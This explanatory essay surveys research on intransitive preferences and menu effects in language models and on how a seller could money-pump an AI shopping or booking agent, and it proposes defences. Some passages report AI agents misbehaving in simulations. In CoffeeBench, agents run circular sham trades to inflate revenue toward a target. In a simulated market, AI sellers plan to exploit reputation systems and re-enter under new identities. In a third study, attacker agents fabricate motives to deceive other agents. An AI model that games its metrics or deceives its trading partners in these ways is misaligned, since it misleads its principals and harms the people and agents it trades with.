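Suppose the booking program picks room a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. This satisfies the weak condition but violates the strong one, which would require it to pick a over c at least 85% of the time. Its usual choices don't form a cycle, since it usually picks a over both other rooms and b over c.

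A model violates the weak condition when its majority choices, the options it picks more than half the time, form a cycle. The standard money pump needs such a cycle because the agent has to be more likely than not to accept every swap, so violating only the strong condition is not enough.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, as does any other model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each. If a language model's choices violate the strong condition by more than chance would explain, no single set of scores with this kind of noise can account for them.

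Chawla and colleagues ran such a test on seven language models with publicly available weights. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

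They measured how far p(a, c) fell short of what the strong condition requires, averaged over all triples, and compared this with the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. The actual shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task, and remained so when they held the wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

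At least some of these violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. We can't estimate how many cycles there were from the average shortfall, because it doesn't distinguish cycles like this one from cases like the booking program's 60%.

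These results are compatible with a cycle rate below 1% in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Chawla and colleagues used smaller models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and items that were harder to tell apart. They also tested a stricter condition, which a model can violate without producing any cycles.

Noise that varies between options can produce such a violation. Suppose the program's valuation of room a changes a lot between runs, while its valuations of b and c barely change. It might pick b over c 92% of the time but a over c only 69% of the time, even though a has the highest value on average. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a separate amount of noise for each event. The test by Chawla and colleagues assumes equal noise, so it doesn't rule out a single ranking in which some options are noisier than others.

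### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. The booking program could produce its percentages by following the ranking abc 60% of the time, bca 25% and cab 15%. It would then pick a over b 75% of the time, whenever it followed abc or cab. If it instead followed each ranking a third of the time, its majority choices would form a cycle, like those of the three raters in the previous section.

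To test this idea, the researchers fitted a statistical model with up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some chance of a purely random answer. They fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices from the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, put Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York. The ranking that the model used most often put Denver forty-first. The model therefore seems to have had a few persistent and very different estimates of Denver's size rather than a single noisy one.

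Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives instead. The human answers came from many people, whereas each mixture found in a language model came from a single model.

The explanation does not account for nine of the 28 combinations of model and task. In these, the fit produced essentially one ranking, although the test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons in the same way could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

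An assistant that uses the same ranking for a whole series of trades won't go round a cycle in that series, even if its answers over many separate runs contain one, but an assistant that switches rankings between trades could. The researchers put each comparison in a separate prompt, so their data don't show whether models keep to one ranking during a series of trades.

Cyclic preferences can also cause problems outside trading. Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yi Xu, Laura Ruis, Tim Rocktäschel and Robert Kirk, who found that such judges' preferences were not transitive and that the resulting rankings depended on the choice of baseline. Suppose a judge prefers model a's answers to b's, b's to c's and c's to a's. If c is the baseline, b ranks above a because b beats c and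 a loses to c, even though the judge prefers a's answers to b's in a direct comparison.

### Adding a worse portfolio

Buchanan and Foster measured cycles and menu effects in twelve models in June 2026. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer at once with a single letter, and the researchers excluded models that reason before answering.

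The test for cycles used triples of options in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c, and measured how often the third choice agreed with the chain. Random choices would score 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1.000, and four of them had a perfect score. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, and its choices formed a cycle in about one in seven of these triples.

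Some of Haiku's cycles may be due to chance, since the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers to each prompt. For open-weight models, they could read the odds of each answer directly from the model. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.957, so about 4% of its triples contained a cycle that was not due to sampling. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.986 with the main wording but 0.890 with a more neutral one.

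To look for menu effects, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, c, with a lower expected return and a higher risk than both a and b. Adding c gave no obvious reason to choose differently between a and b, but it changed the models' odds of choosing one over the other.

The researchers first separated this effect from the models' bias towards certain positions by presenting each menu of two portfolios twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of choosing "A" over "B" is 1.5 when portfolio x is A and y is B, and −0.5 after the swap. The model's preference for x over y is half the difference between these numbers, or 1.0, and its bias towards the letter A is half their sum, or 0.5. Buchanan and Foster made a similar correction for menus of three.

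Without a correction, the effect of position could easily hide the effect of the menu. When the researchers offered the same portfolio under two letters, most of the models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Among the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that required a trade-off between the two, and 42% of choices between portfolios of nearly equal value to the model. In the choices that position decided, swapping the labels reversed which portfolio the model chose.

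Their score for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is

IIA score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds of a over b when c joins the menu. If the odds do not change, D is 0 and the score is 1. If they change by a factor of three in either direction, e^|D| is 3 and the score is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the change in odds that would produce each model's average score if every menu had the same effect.

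| Model | Transitivity score | IIA score | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
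| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 times |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15.4 times |

GPT-4o had no cycles in this test but had one of the lowest IIA scores. This fits the first section's point that an agent can have menu effects without cyclic preferences.

A low IIA score means that the odds shifted, which can happen without reversing the model's choice. If the odds of a over b are 1,000 to 1, dividing them by 15.4 leaves them at about 65 to 1, and the model still picks a 98% of the time. If they start at 2 to 1, the same shift makes b the usual choice. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent.

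The IIA score also penalises decisive models. If we multiply all of a model's internal scores by four, its ranking stays the same, but D becomes four times as large. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk at different scales. The IIA score was 0.948 at the smallest scale, 0.857 at twice that scale and 0.496 at four times that scale. Of the twelve models in the table, Gemma 4 had the largest scale and the lowest IIA score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest scale and the highest IIA score. Decisiveness may therefore explain part of the difference between them.

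The researchers had to estimate the odds for the Claude and GPT models from samples. Random error in these estimates, in either direction, makes D look larger and so lowers the IIA score, even if the menu has no effect.

Developers can reduce these shifts by training against them. In another experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, and penalised it when position or an added portfolio changed the odds of its choices. The IIA score was higher than in training without most of these penalties, rising from 0.587 to 0.800 for a more cautious attitude and from 0.355 to 0.948 for a nearly risk-neutral one. But the cautious version's transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in five of 120 triples. A model can do well on this IIA test and still have cycles, because the test only adds portfolios that are worse than both of the others.

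### One added label in a decision model

Some companies sell specialized models that take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested one such model, Jev, with 299,463 calls. They registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

The tasks were to identify what a customer wanted or what a news story was about. These questions have right answers, so the results concern classification, not preferences. For each text, the researchers compared the probability of the right label with that of the most likely wrong one. They then added a third label and measured how much the odds between the original two changed.

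The changes are in nats, a unit of log-odds based on the natural logarithm. A shift of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by e, about 2.72. In the two main collections of texts, a single added label typically shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats.

These figures cover only contested texts, the quarter or so in which each of the two labels had a probability of at least 5%. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so the researchers sent every list twice and subtracted the random variation. That variation was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, not much smaller than the effect of an unrelated label.

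The added label also sometimes changed Jev's top answer. Across all the banking queries, the top answer changed in 5–6% of cases when the label was unrelated, random or merely similar to one of the originals, compared with 1% when an identical request was repeated. For contested banking queries, the added label changed the top answer in 14–16% of cases.

Some of these changes are consistent with IIA, because the added label may itself have become the top answer. But that can't explain many of the changes caused by unrelated labels, because a label needs at least a third of the probability to come first among three, and these received about 0.1% on average. Nearly all of the changes they caused must therefore have been reversals between the original two labels, though random variation accounts for some of them.

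When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the top answer changed more often, in 15% of all banking queries and 31% of contested ones. The paraphrase may often have become the top answer itself, since it scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of the contested cases.

Adding a paraphrase is like adding "feline" to the list of pets in the previous section. The right label's average probability was 65.6% before the researchers added the paraphrase and 64.0% afterwards. The paraphrase took its share mainly from the original wrong label, which violates Luce's condition. If Jev had satisfied the condition and treated the two wordings as equally good, the right label's probability would have fallen to about 49%.

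Longer lists had larger effects. The typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options and 1.02 nats with 255, when most of the added options were unrelated. A shift of one nat can lower a 70% chance of choosing one label over another to 46% or raise it to 86%. But overall accuracy fell only from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255.

### The cost of scoring options separately

Rajput and colleagues also tried a version of the previous section's remedy, which is to score each option without the list. They asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then barely changed the relative scores of the original two, typically by at most 0.02 nats.

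However, Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than when it saw the options as one list. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for the list. One plausible reason is that a list shows the model which distinctions matter. Several labels might seem to fit a complaint about a bank card, and the model may need to see them together to pick the most specific one.

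Separate scoring is not always less accurate. Kev-4B, a small model that scores every option independently, was right 74.7% of the time on contested texts with two options, compared with 72.9% for Jev. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 57.8% and Jev's to 62.7%. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring.

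Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general-purpose language model, reacted much more strongly to added options. The researchers gave it the whole list in its prompt and read the probability of each label. One added label typically shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, or a factor of two to three. The hotel-booking program also reads its options as a list, so Qwen may be a better guide to its behaviour than Jev is. But Qwen is a small model not trained as an assistant, and it was much less accurate than Jev on the contested texts.

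The 8.7-point loss was measured on tasks where each text has one correct label. For purchases, the loss from scoring options separately would depend on how much seeing the other products helps the agent judge each one.

### Decoys and shopping agents

Marketing researchers have long studied how adding a product changes people's choices. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines two classic cases, in both of which the added product makes one of the original two more popular. In the attraction effect, the added product is clearly worse than that original but not clearly worse than the other. In the compromise effect, the added product makes that original look like a middle option. The booking program shows a compromise effect when it switches to room b after the site lists the cheaper room c.

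The portfolio experiment did not test for the attraction effect, because the added portfolio was worse than both of the others. A hotel could test for it by listing a copy of room b at $150 next to the original at $140. The copy is clearly worse than the original, but neither clearly better nor clearly worse than room a, which costs $180.

Language models respond to decoys of this kind. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues, who found the attraction effect in models trained to follow instructions, and compares the effect with shifts of 20–30% in people's choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Bösch found in 2025 that decoys systematically influenced which products agents chose when they used a shop's website through its graphical interface. This is a menu effect, but it does not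 by itself imply that an agent's usual choice reversed.

On a real website, an added product can also move the others down the page. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a benchmark in which shopping agents chose from the top half of the products 77% of the time. If a hotel adds a room at the top of its list, the agent may change its choice because the positions changed, even if it would have ignored the same room at the bottom. The Jev experiment controlled for position by putting the labels in every possible order.

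Shopping agents also react strongly when a shop changes how it presents the same products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents looked at two products in an online shop and put one in the basket. The researchers varied prices, ratings, the order of the products and messages such as "This product is a best seller!" Some of these effects on the agents' choices exceeded 90 percentage points, while each factor changed people's choices by less than 10 points on average.

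A shift of more than 50 points must reverse the usual choice. The reversal may be sensible, because a better rating or a lower price is a good reason to buy a product, unlike its position in the list. The main experiments always offered exactly two products, so they measured sensitivity to descriptions, not violations of IIA.

### Whether reasoning and scale help

The models in that shopping experiment wrote out their thoughts before each action. There is less evidence about how reasoning affects cycles and menu effects. Among the seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, had the largest excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity on all four tasks. It was also the smallest of the seven, so its size may explain the violations, but reasoning clearly did not make its choices consistent.

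When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the bias towards one position became stronger in all four. It grew from 0.17 to 2.63 nats for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also changed direction for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it. They did this check only for position bias, not for the effect of an added portfolio.

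None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, those models should have fewer cycles than the ones from 2025. We can't assume that menu effects have also declined. In the portfolio experiment, GPT-4o had a lower IIA score than GPT-4o mini, as did Qwen 3 14B compared with Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B compared with Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models' greater decisiveness may account for some of this, but these scores show no sign that menu effects disappear as models grow.

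## Whether a trained agent can be made to lose money by changing its menu

A menu effect costs an AI agent's principal nothing by itself. The hotel that adds and removes room c can keep collecting change fees from the booking program only if several conditions hold together:

- The program's choice reverses, so that it picks b when the site lists c and a when it doesn't.
- Each time, it prefers the other room by more than the fee.
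- The hotel can change the list between offers.
- The reservation carries over, so each swap starts from the result of the last one.
- Nothing stops the program from paying to undo a swap it has just paid for.

The program must also react only to the list on its screen, since a program that foresaw the later lists could keep room a.

The size of the menu effect limits the fee. Suppose the program always takes the room with the higher score, and a $10 difference in price changes the log-odds between two rooms by one nat. Room b leads a by 0.2 nats when the site lists c, and a leads b by 0.1 nats when it doesn't. The program will pay up to $2 to switch to b and up to $1 to switch back, so the hotel can earn at most $3 per round trip, the dollar value of the 0.3-nat menu effect. Buchanan and Foster found that menu effects show up in a model's choices only when the model is nearly indifferent,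 so a pump would presumably need low fees.

The online post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that nobody can pump an agent with cyclic preferences if those preferences are worth less to it than the smallest possible payment. Gustafsson proposed charging such an agent a small chance of a payment instead. The post objects that a trader can't physically produce arbitrarily small chances. But a website can charge a single cent, so this limit protects few preferences that matter to a company.

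Another post, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, reports that a few months of searching turned up no convincing case among people, although people do have intransitive preferences. Perhaps the conditions for a money pump rarely occur together, but shopping agents could make some of them more common. An online seller decides what each visitor sees, and a purchase stays on the customer's account even if a different instance of the agent handles the next one.

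### Losses from chance

Language models usually choose partly by chance, so a trader can profit from one even if its usual choice never reverses. Suppose the booking program picks b over a 47.5% of the time when the site doesn't list c, a log-odds of −0.1. Listing c raises the log-odds by 0.3 nats, to 0.2, and the program then picks b 55% of the time. Adding one label typically had a similar effect on Jev.

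Whenever the program holds a, the hotel lists c and offers a swap to b. Whenever the program holds b, the hotel removes c and offers a swap to a. We can ignore the effect of the fee on the program's choices for now. If the program accepts the swap to b with probability p and the swap to a with probability q, the hotel needs 1/p offers on average to sell one and 1/q to sell the other. It collects two fees in that time, so

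fees per offer = 2 / (1/p + 1/q) = 2pq / (p + q).

The hotel earns about 0.54 fees per offer when p is 0.55 and q is 0.525. If it never lists c, p falls to 0.475 and the hotel still earns about 0.50 fees per offer. Over 100 offers, then, about 50 fees come from the program's randomness and only about four more from changing the menu.

The developer might try to reduce the randomness by asking the program many times and following the majority.

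| How the program chooses | Fees per offer if the hotel lists c only when offering b | Fees per offer if the list never changes |
|---|---|---|
| one chance-based choice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| majority of 101 such choices | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| always the higher-scoring room | 1 | 0, after at most one trade |

A more decisive program loses less money to a hotel that never changes its list, but more to a hotel that does. Lowering the program's sampling temperature has the same effect.

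A large menu effect raises the hotel's earnings more than a small one, even when the program chooses by chance. GPT-4o's score in the portfolio experiment corresponds to a 5.6-fold change in odds. If a menu effect of that size moved the program from favouring a to favouring b just as strongly, the hotel would earn an average of 0.70 fees per offer, compared with 0.42 if it left c off the list.

A fee makes the program less likely to accept a swap, but high fees can still be profitable because the program's choices are partly random. If a $10 fee lowers the log-odds of accepting each swap by one nat, the program accepts about 30% of the time, and the hotel earns about $3.00 per offer. The hotel would earn about $2.70 per offer even if it never changed the list. A program that always took the higher-scoring option would refuse to pay $10.

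The hotel doesn't need to predict individual choices either. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* proves a similar result for purchases that vary randomly with prices. In the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can extract as much money as one who foresees every price and purchase.

When the list never changes, the program has one fixed score for each room, so its underlying preferences are transitive and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But it repeatedly pays to return to a room it has already had. A loss therefore does not prove that an agent has cyclic preferences or menu effects.

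### Separating a menu effect from noise

An experiment on the hotel's scheme would need a control condition with the same rooms, fees and number of offers. Reversing the timing is a better control than keeping the list constant. The site would then list c when the program holds b and remove it when the program holds a.

| When the site lists c | Fees per offer |
|---|---|
| only when the program holds a | 0.54 |
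| never | 0.50 |
| always | 0.50 |
| only when the program holds b | 0.46 |

The list changes just as often with reversed timing, so a program that simply became more willing to trade whenever the list changed would pay as much as under the hotel's scheme. Reversing the timing also gives the experimenter a larger difference to detect, between 0.54 and 0.46 rather than between 0.54 and 0.50. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference would take about 700 offers under each schedule, compared with about 2,700 for the smaller one.

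The experimenter could also multiply the odds of acceptance around the loop. Under the hotel's scheme, the odds of accepting b are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and the odds of accepting a are 0.525/0.475, or 1.11. Their product is 1.35, which is e^0.3, the full menu effect. With a constant list, the product is exactly 1, however random the program is. The same is true of a loop of three or more rooms if each has a fixed score. A fee or a general reluctance to change reservations lowers the product, but comparing schedules removes this effect if it lowers the log-odds equally under every schedule.

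The experimenter should also vary the order of the rooms, test a single version of the model, and decide beforehand whether the model can see its earlier trades. A single set of scores with random noise may not explain the model's inconsistent choices. Chawla and colleagues found that independent noise around a single ranking does not account for the inconsistencies in the models they tested.

Agents can also trade goods in a circle for a consistent reason. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy in which AI agents run coffee businesses. When two GPT-6 Astra agents each had a revenue target, they sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, in every run. Each ended up with as much coffee as before and $30,000 of recorded revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined the deal because it had "no real economic substance". The trades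 were bad accounting, but the revenue targets can explain them without cyclic preferences.

### Whether every language model can be pumped

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences because of how they produce text. On this account, a model choosing between two actions predicts which answer is most likely to come next rather than comparing the actions' value, and that prediction can draw on several preference rankings at once.

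Goldstein's example is a model that gives the ranking abc a probability of 40%, and bca, cab and cba 20% each. It therefore gives a 60% probability each to a being better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. If it always gives the most likely answer, its preferences form a cycle, and it will pay a small price for each swap around the cycle.

A model can give every possible ranking some probability and still have no such cycle, so it is too strong to claim, as Goldstein does, that any model that spreads its probability over enough rankings will have one somewhere. For example, if abc keeps its 40% and each of the other five rankings gets 12%, the model prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, each with a probability of 64%. The same can happen with more options. If each ranking comes from fixed scores plus independent noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, all rankings are possible but the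 majority choices never form a cycle.

The number of cycles therefore has to be measured for each model. Four of the twelve models in the portfolio experiment showed no cycles. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) notes that later stress tests of the values that Mazeika and colleagues measured found substantial incoherence, and considers the evidence for coherent values contested.

Goldstein adds that a model which samples its answers can be pumped if it gives some probability to two different rankings. A trader can profit from such a model, but the booking program with fixed scores would lose money in the same way. These losses come from randomness and do not require cyclic preferences.

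Goldstein acknowledges that the argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate sessions. Within one conversation, a model has access to its earlier choices, so after choosing a over b and b over c, it can choose a over c to match. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice and suggests that each conversation might amount to a separate agent with its own preferences.

Goldstein sees a possible safety benefit in this. If AI systems that control resources turned against people, people might use money pumps to take those resources away, which would be easier if conversations were short. But a system that could manage substantial resources could presumably also keep a record of its trades outside the conversation, so anyone relying on the pump would have to prevent that too.

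### Tests with bets and trades

The most direct test would be to give a model an item, offer it a series of swaps, each for a price, and count its losses. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and none seems to have changed the list between offers, as the hotel does.

Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who constructed money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences and Dutch books against models with inconsistent probabilities. This work supports the claim that such pumps are possible, but Andrews describes it only briefly and doesn't say how long a series of trades would last or how much a principal would lose.

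The same survey describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. They scored its consistency on a scale where 1 means that a single utility function could explain all the choices. The average was above 0.997 in each of four domains, which roughly means that tightening the budgets by less than 0.3% would remove the inconsistencies. Andrews points out that tests with more goods might be harder to pass. The experiment also offered the same two goods throughout, so it couldn't detect the kind of menu effect that the hotel exploits.

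The figures for bets are better. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, one model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two adjacent ranges, but 81.67% for the two combined. A trader could bet on each smaller range and against the combined one, and profit by about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the stock did.

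For each set of answers, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee. The average was 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

Nobody placed these bets, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the profits as a measure of incoherence. Some of that incoherence may be due to chance, since each question in the main experiment went to a separate session. Exploiting inconsistent probabilities doesn't require the model to prefer one product to another, so the profits don't measure how much a shopping agent would lose through a menu effect.

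A theoretical result limits the losses from one kind of inconsistency in probabilities. Suppose a model's present forecast differs from the average forecast it expects to make after learning more. A trader can then offer it contracts that it considers fair at each step but that together guarantee a loss. Let D be the largest difference between the two forecasts in the probability of any event. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of the model's initial wealth that the trader can be sure of taking, if the model can't lose more than it has:

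maximum share = D / (1 + D).

When D is 0.1, this is about 9%. The formula covers contracts on forecasts, so it doesn't limit the fees from repeated swaps between hotel rooms.

### Sellers who influence AI shoppers

There is much more evidence that sellers can influence what AI agents buy. This differs from a money pump because an agent that pays more for a product after reading a sales message may end up with something it didn't have before. It may also have a good reason to pay more if the message contains information.

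Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed language models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a short sales message to one. They then raised that product's price until the models recommended it only half the time. They also varied the order of the products and which one had the message. The main results cover seven models and 113,472 trials.

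In six of the message conditions, the promoted product was chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices, so the choices alone hardly distinguished the messages. But the price increase that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. The messages included "Recommended by audio experts" and claims about how many customers had chosen the product. Jev's choices changed little under most messages but shifted with the strongest claims about popularity.

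In one comparison, the card for one product said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the card for the other said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. These statements are equivalent, but the models would pay one of the largest price premiums in the study for the product with the positive wording.

A seller could try to turn this into a money pump without changing the menu. The seller would describe headphones b positively and headphones a negatively, and charge the agent to exchange a for b. It would then swap the descriptions and charge the agent to exchange b for a. Buecheler and colleagues did not test this, since each of their trials ended with one recommendation. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, each trial ended once the agent put a product in the basket. Neither study shows whether an agent would pay to reverse its own purchase.

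*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) offers some evidence on whether sellers would try such schemes. In a simulated market, AI sellers planned to exploit weaknesses in the reputation system, although nobody had told them to. All of them planned to take advantage of the end of the simulation, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them, and in about 63% of cases they planned to return under a new identity. This suggests that some AI sellers would use a weakness once they had found it, but the results cover only plans to abuse reputations and don't show that sellers would discover menu effects.

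### Practical defences

A developer could give every instance of the booking program a shared record of the program's past reservations, fees and lists of options. When the hotel offers to swap b back for a, the program could reuse its earlier choice between those rooms instead of choosing again. This would stop repeated losses, whether they come from chance or from menu effects. But the program may then have to act against its current preference, as in resolute choice.

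The record also has to be reliable. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a 2026 study of mechanisms against bad-faith traders, describes a simulated market in which honest agents trusted a public list of past trades over unverified claims, so early attempts to deceive them had little effect. The researchers then had the attackers cite real trades and invent motives for them. The program can use a record to check which room it held on Monday, but it shouldn't automatically believe the hotel's explanation for the trade.

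Limits on reversals are simpler to enforce. If the program can never return to a room it has given up, a hotel can collect at most one change fee with two rooms to trade, and at most n − 1 fees with n rooms. Without the limit, the chance-based program would pay about 54 fees in 100 offers.

A complete ban would also block sensible reversals, such as paying $1 to return to room a after its price falls by $50. The developer could instead allow a return only if the total cost, including every fee so far, is lower than when the program last held that room. A round trip could then never leave the company with the same room and less money. Gustafsson would treat the past fees as sunk costs, but the company wants to limit its total spending.

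The hotel might get around either rule by renaming room a or changing a trivial detail. The check has to treat the new offer as effectively the old room, which again raises the problem of deciding when two outcomes count as the same. It should also apply to the whole account rather than one seller, because a seller may return under another name.

Sometimes the program will have a good reason to break the rule. For example, it may learn after switching to b that builders are working next door. It could then ask its principal to confirm the change. The request should show the earlier reservations and the total paid in fees, because someone who sees only "change to room a for $1" may well agree. Asking about every small purchase would defeat much of the purpose of delegating them, so the program might ask only about large payments. In that case the limit should apply to the running total, because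 otherwise the hotel can collect a $1 fee 50 times without anyone checking.

Developers can try to remove the inconsistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained language models against an adversary that searched for profitable sets of bets across their separate answers. The training removed this weakness on material the models had not seen before, although one run with a larger model failed under settings chosen for a smaller one. The method targets inconsistent answers and bets, so a developer would still have to test whether it reduces menu effects in shopping. Scoring each product separately would prevent menu effects directly but might reduce accuracy.

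None of the checks on repeated trades would catch a hotel that deletes room c once to sell the more expensive room, because the program never reverses that booking. The program would be better protected if the seller didn't control the menu. It could collect rooms from several sites, keep rooms that disappear on its own list for comparison, and check whether leaving out c changes its choice between a and b.
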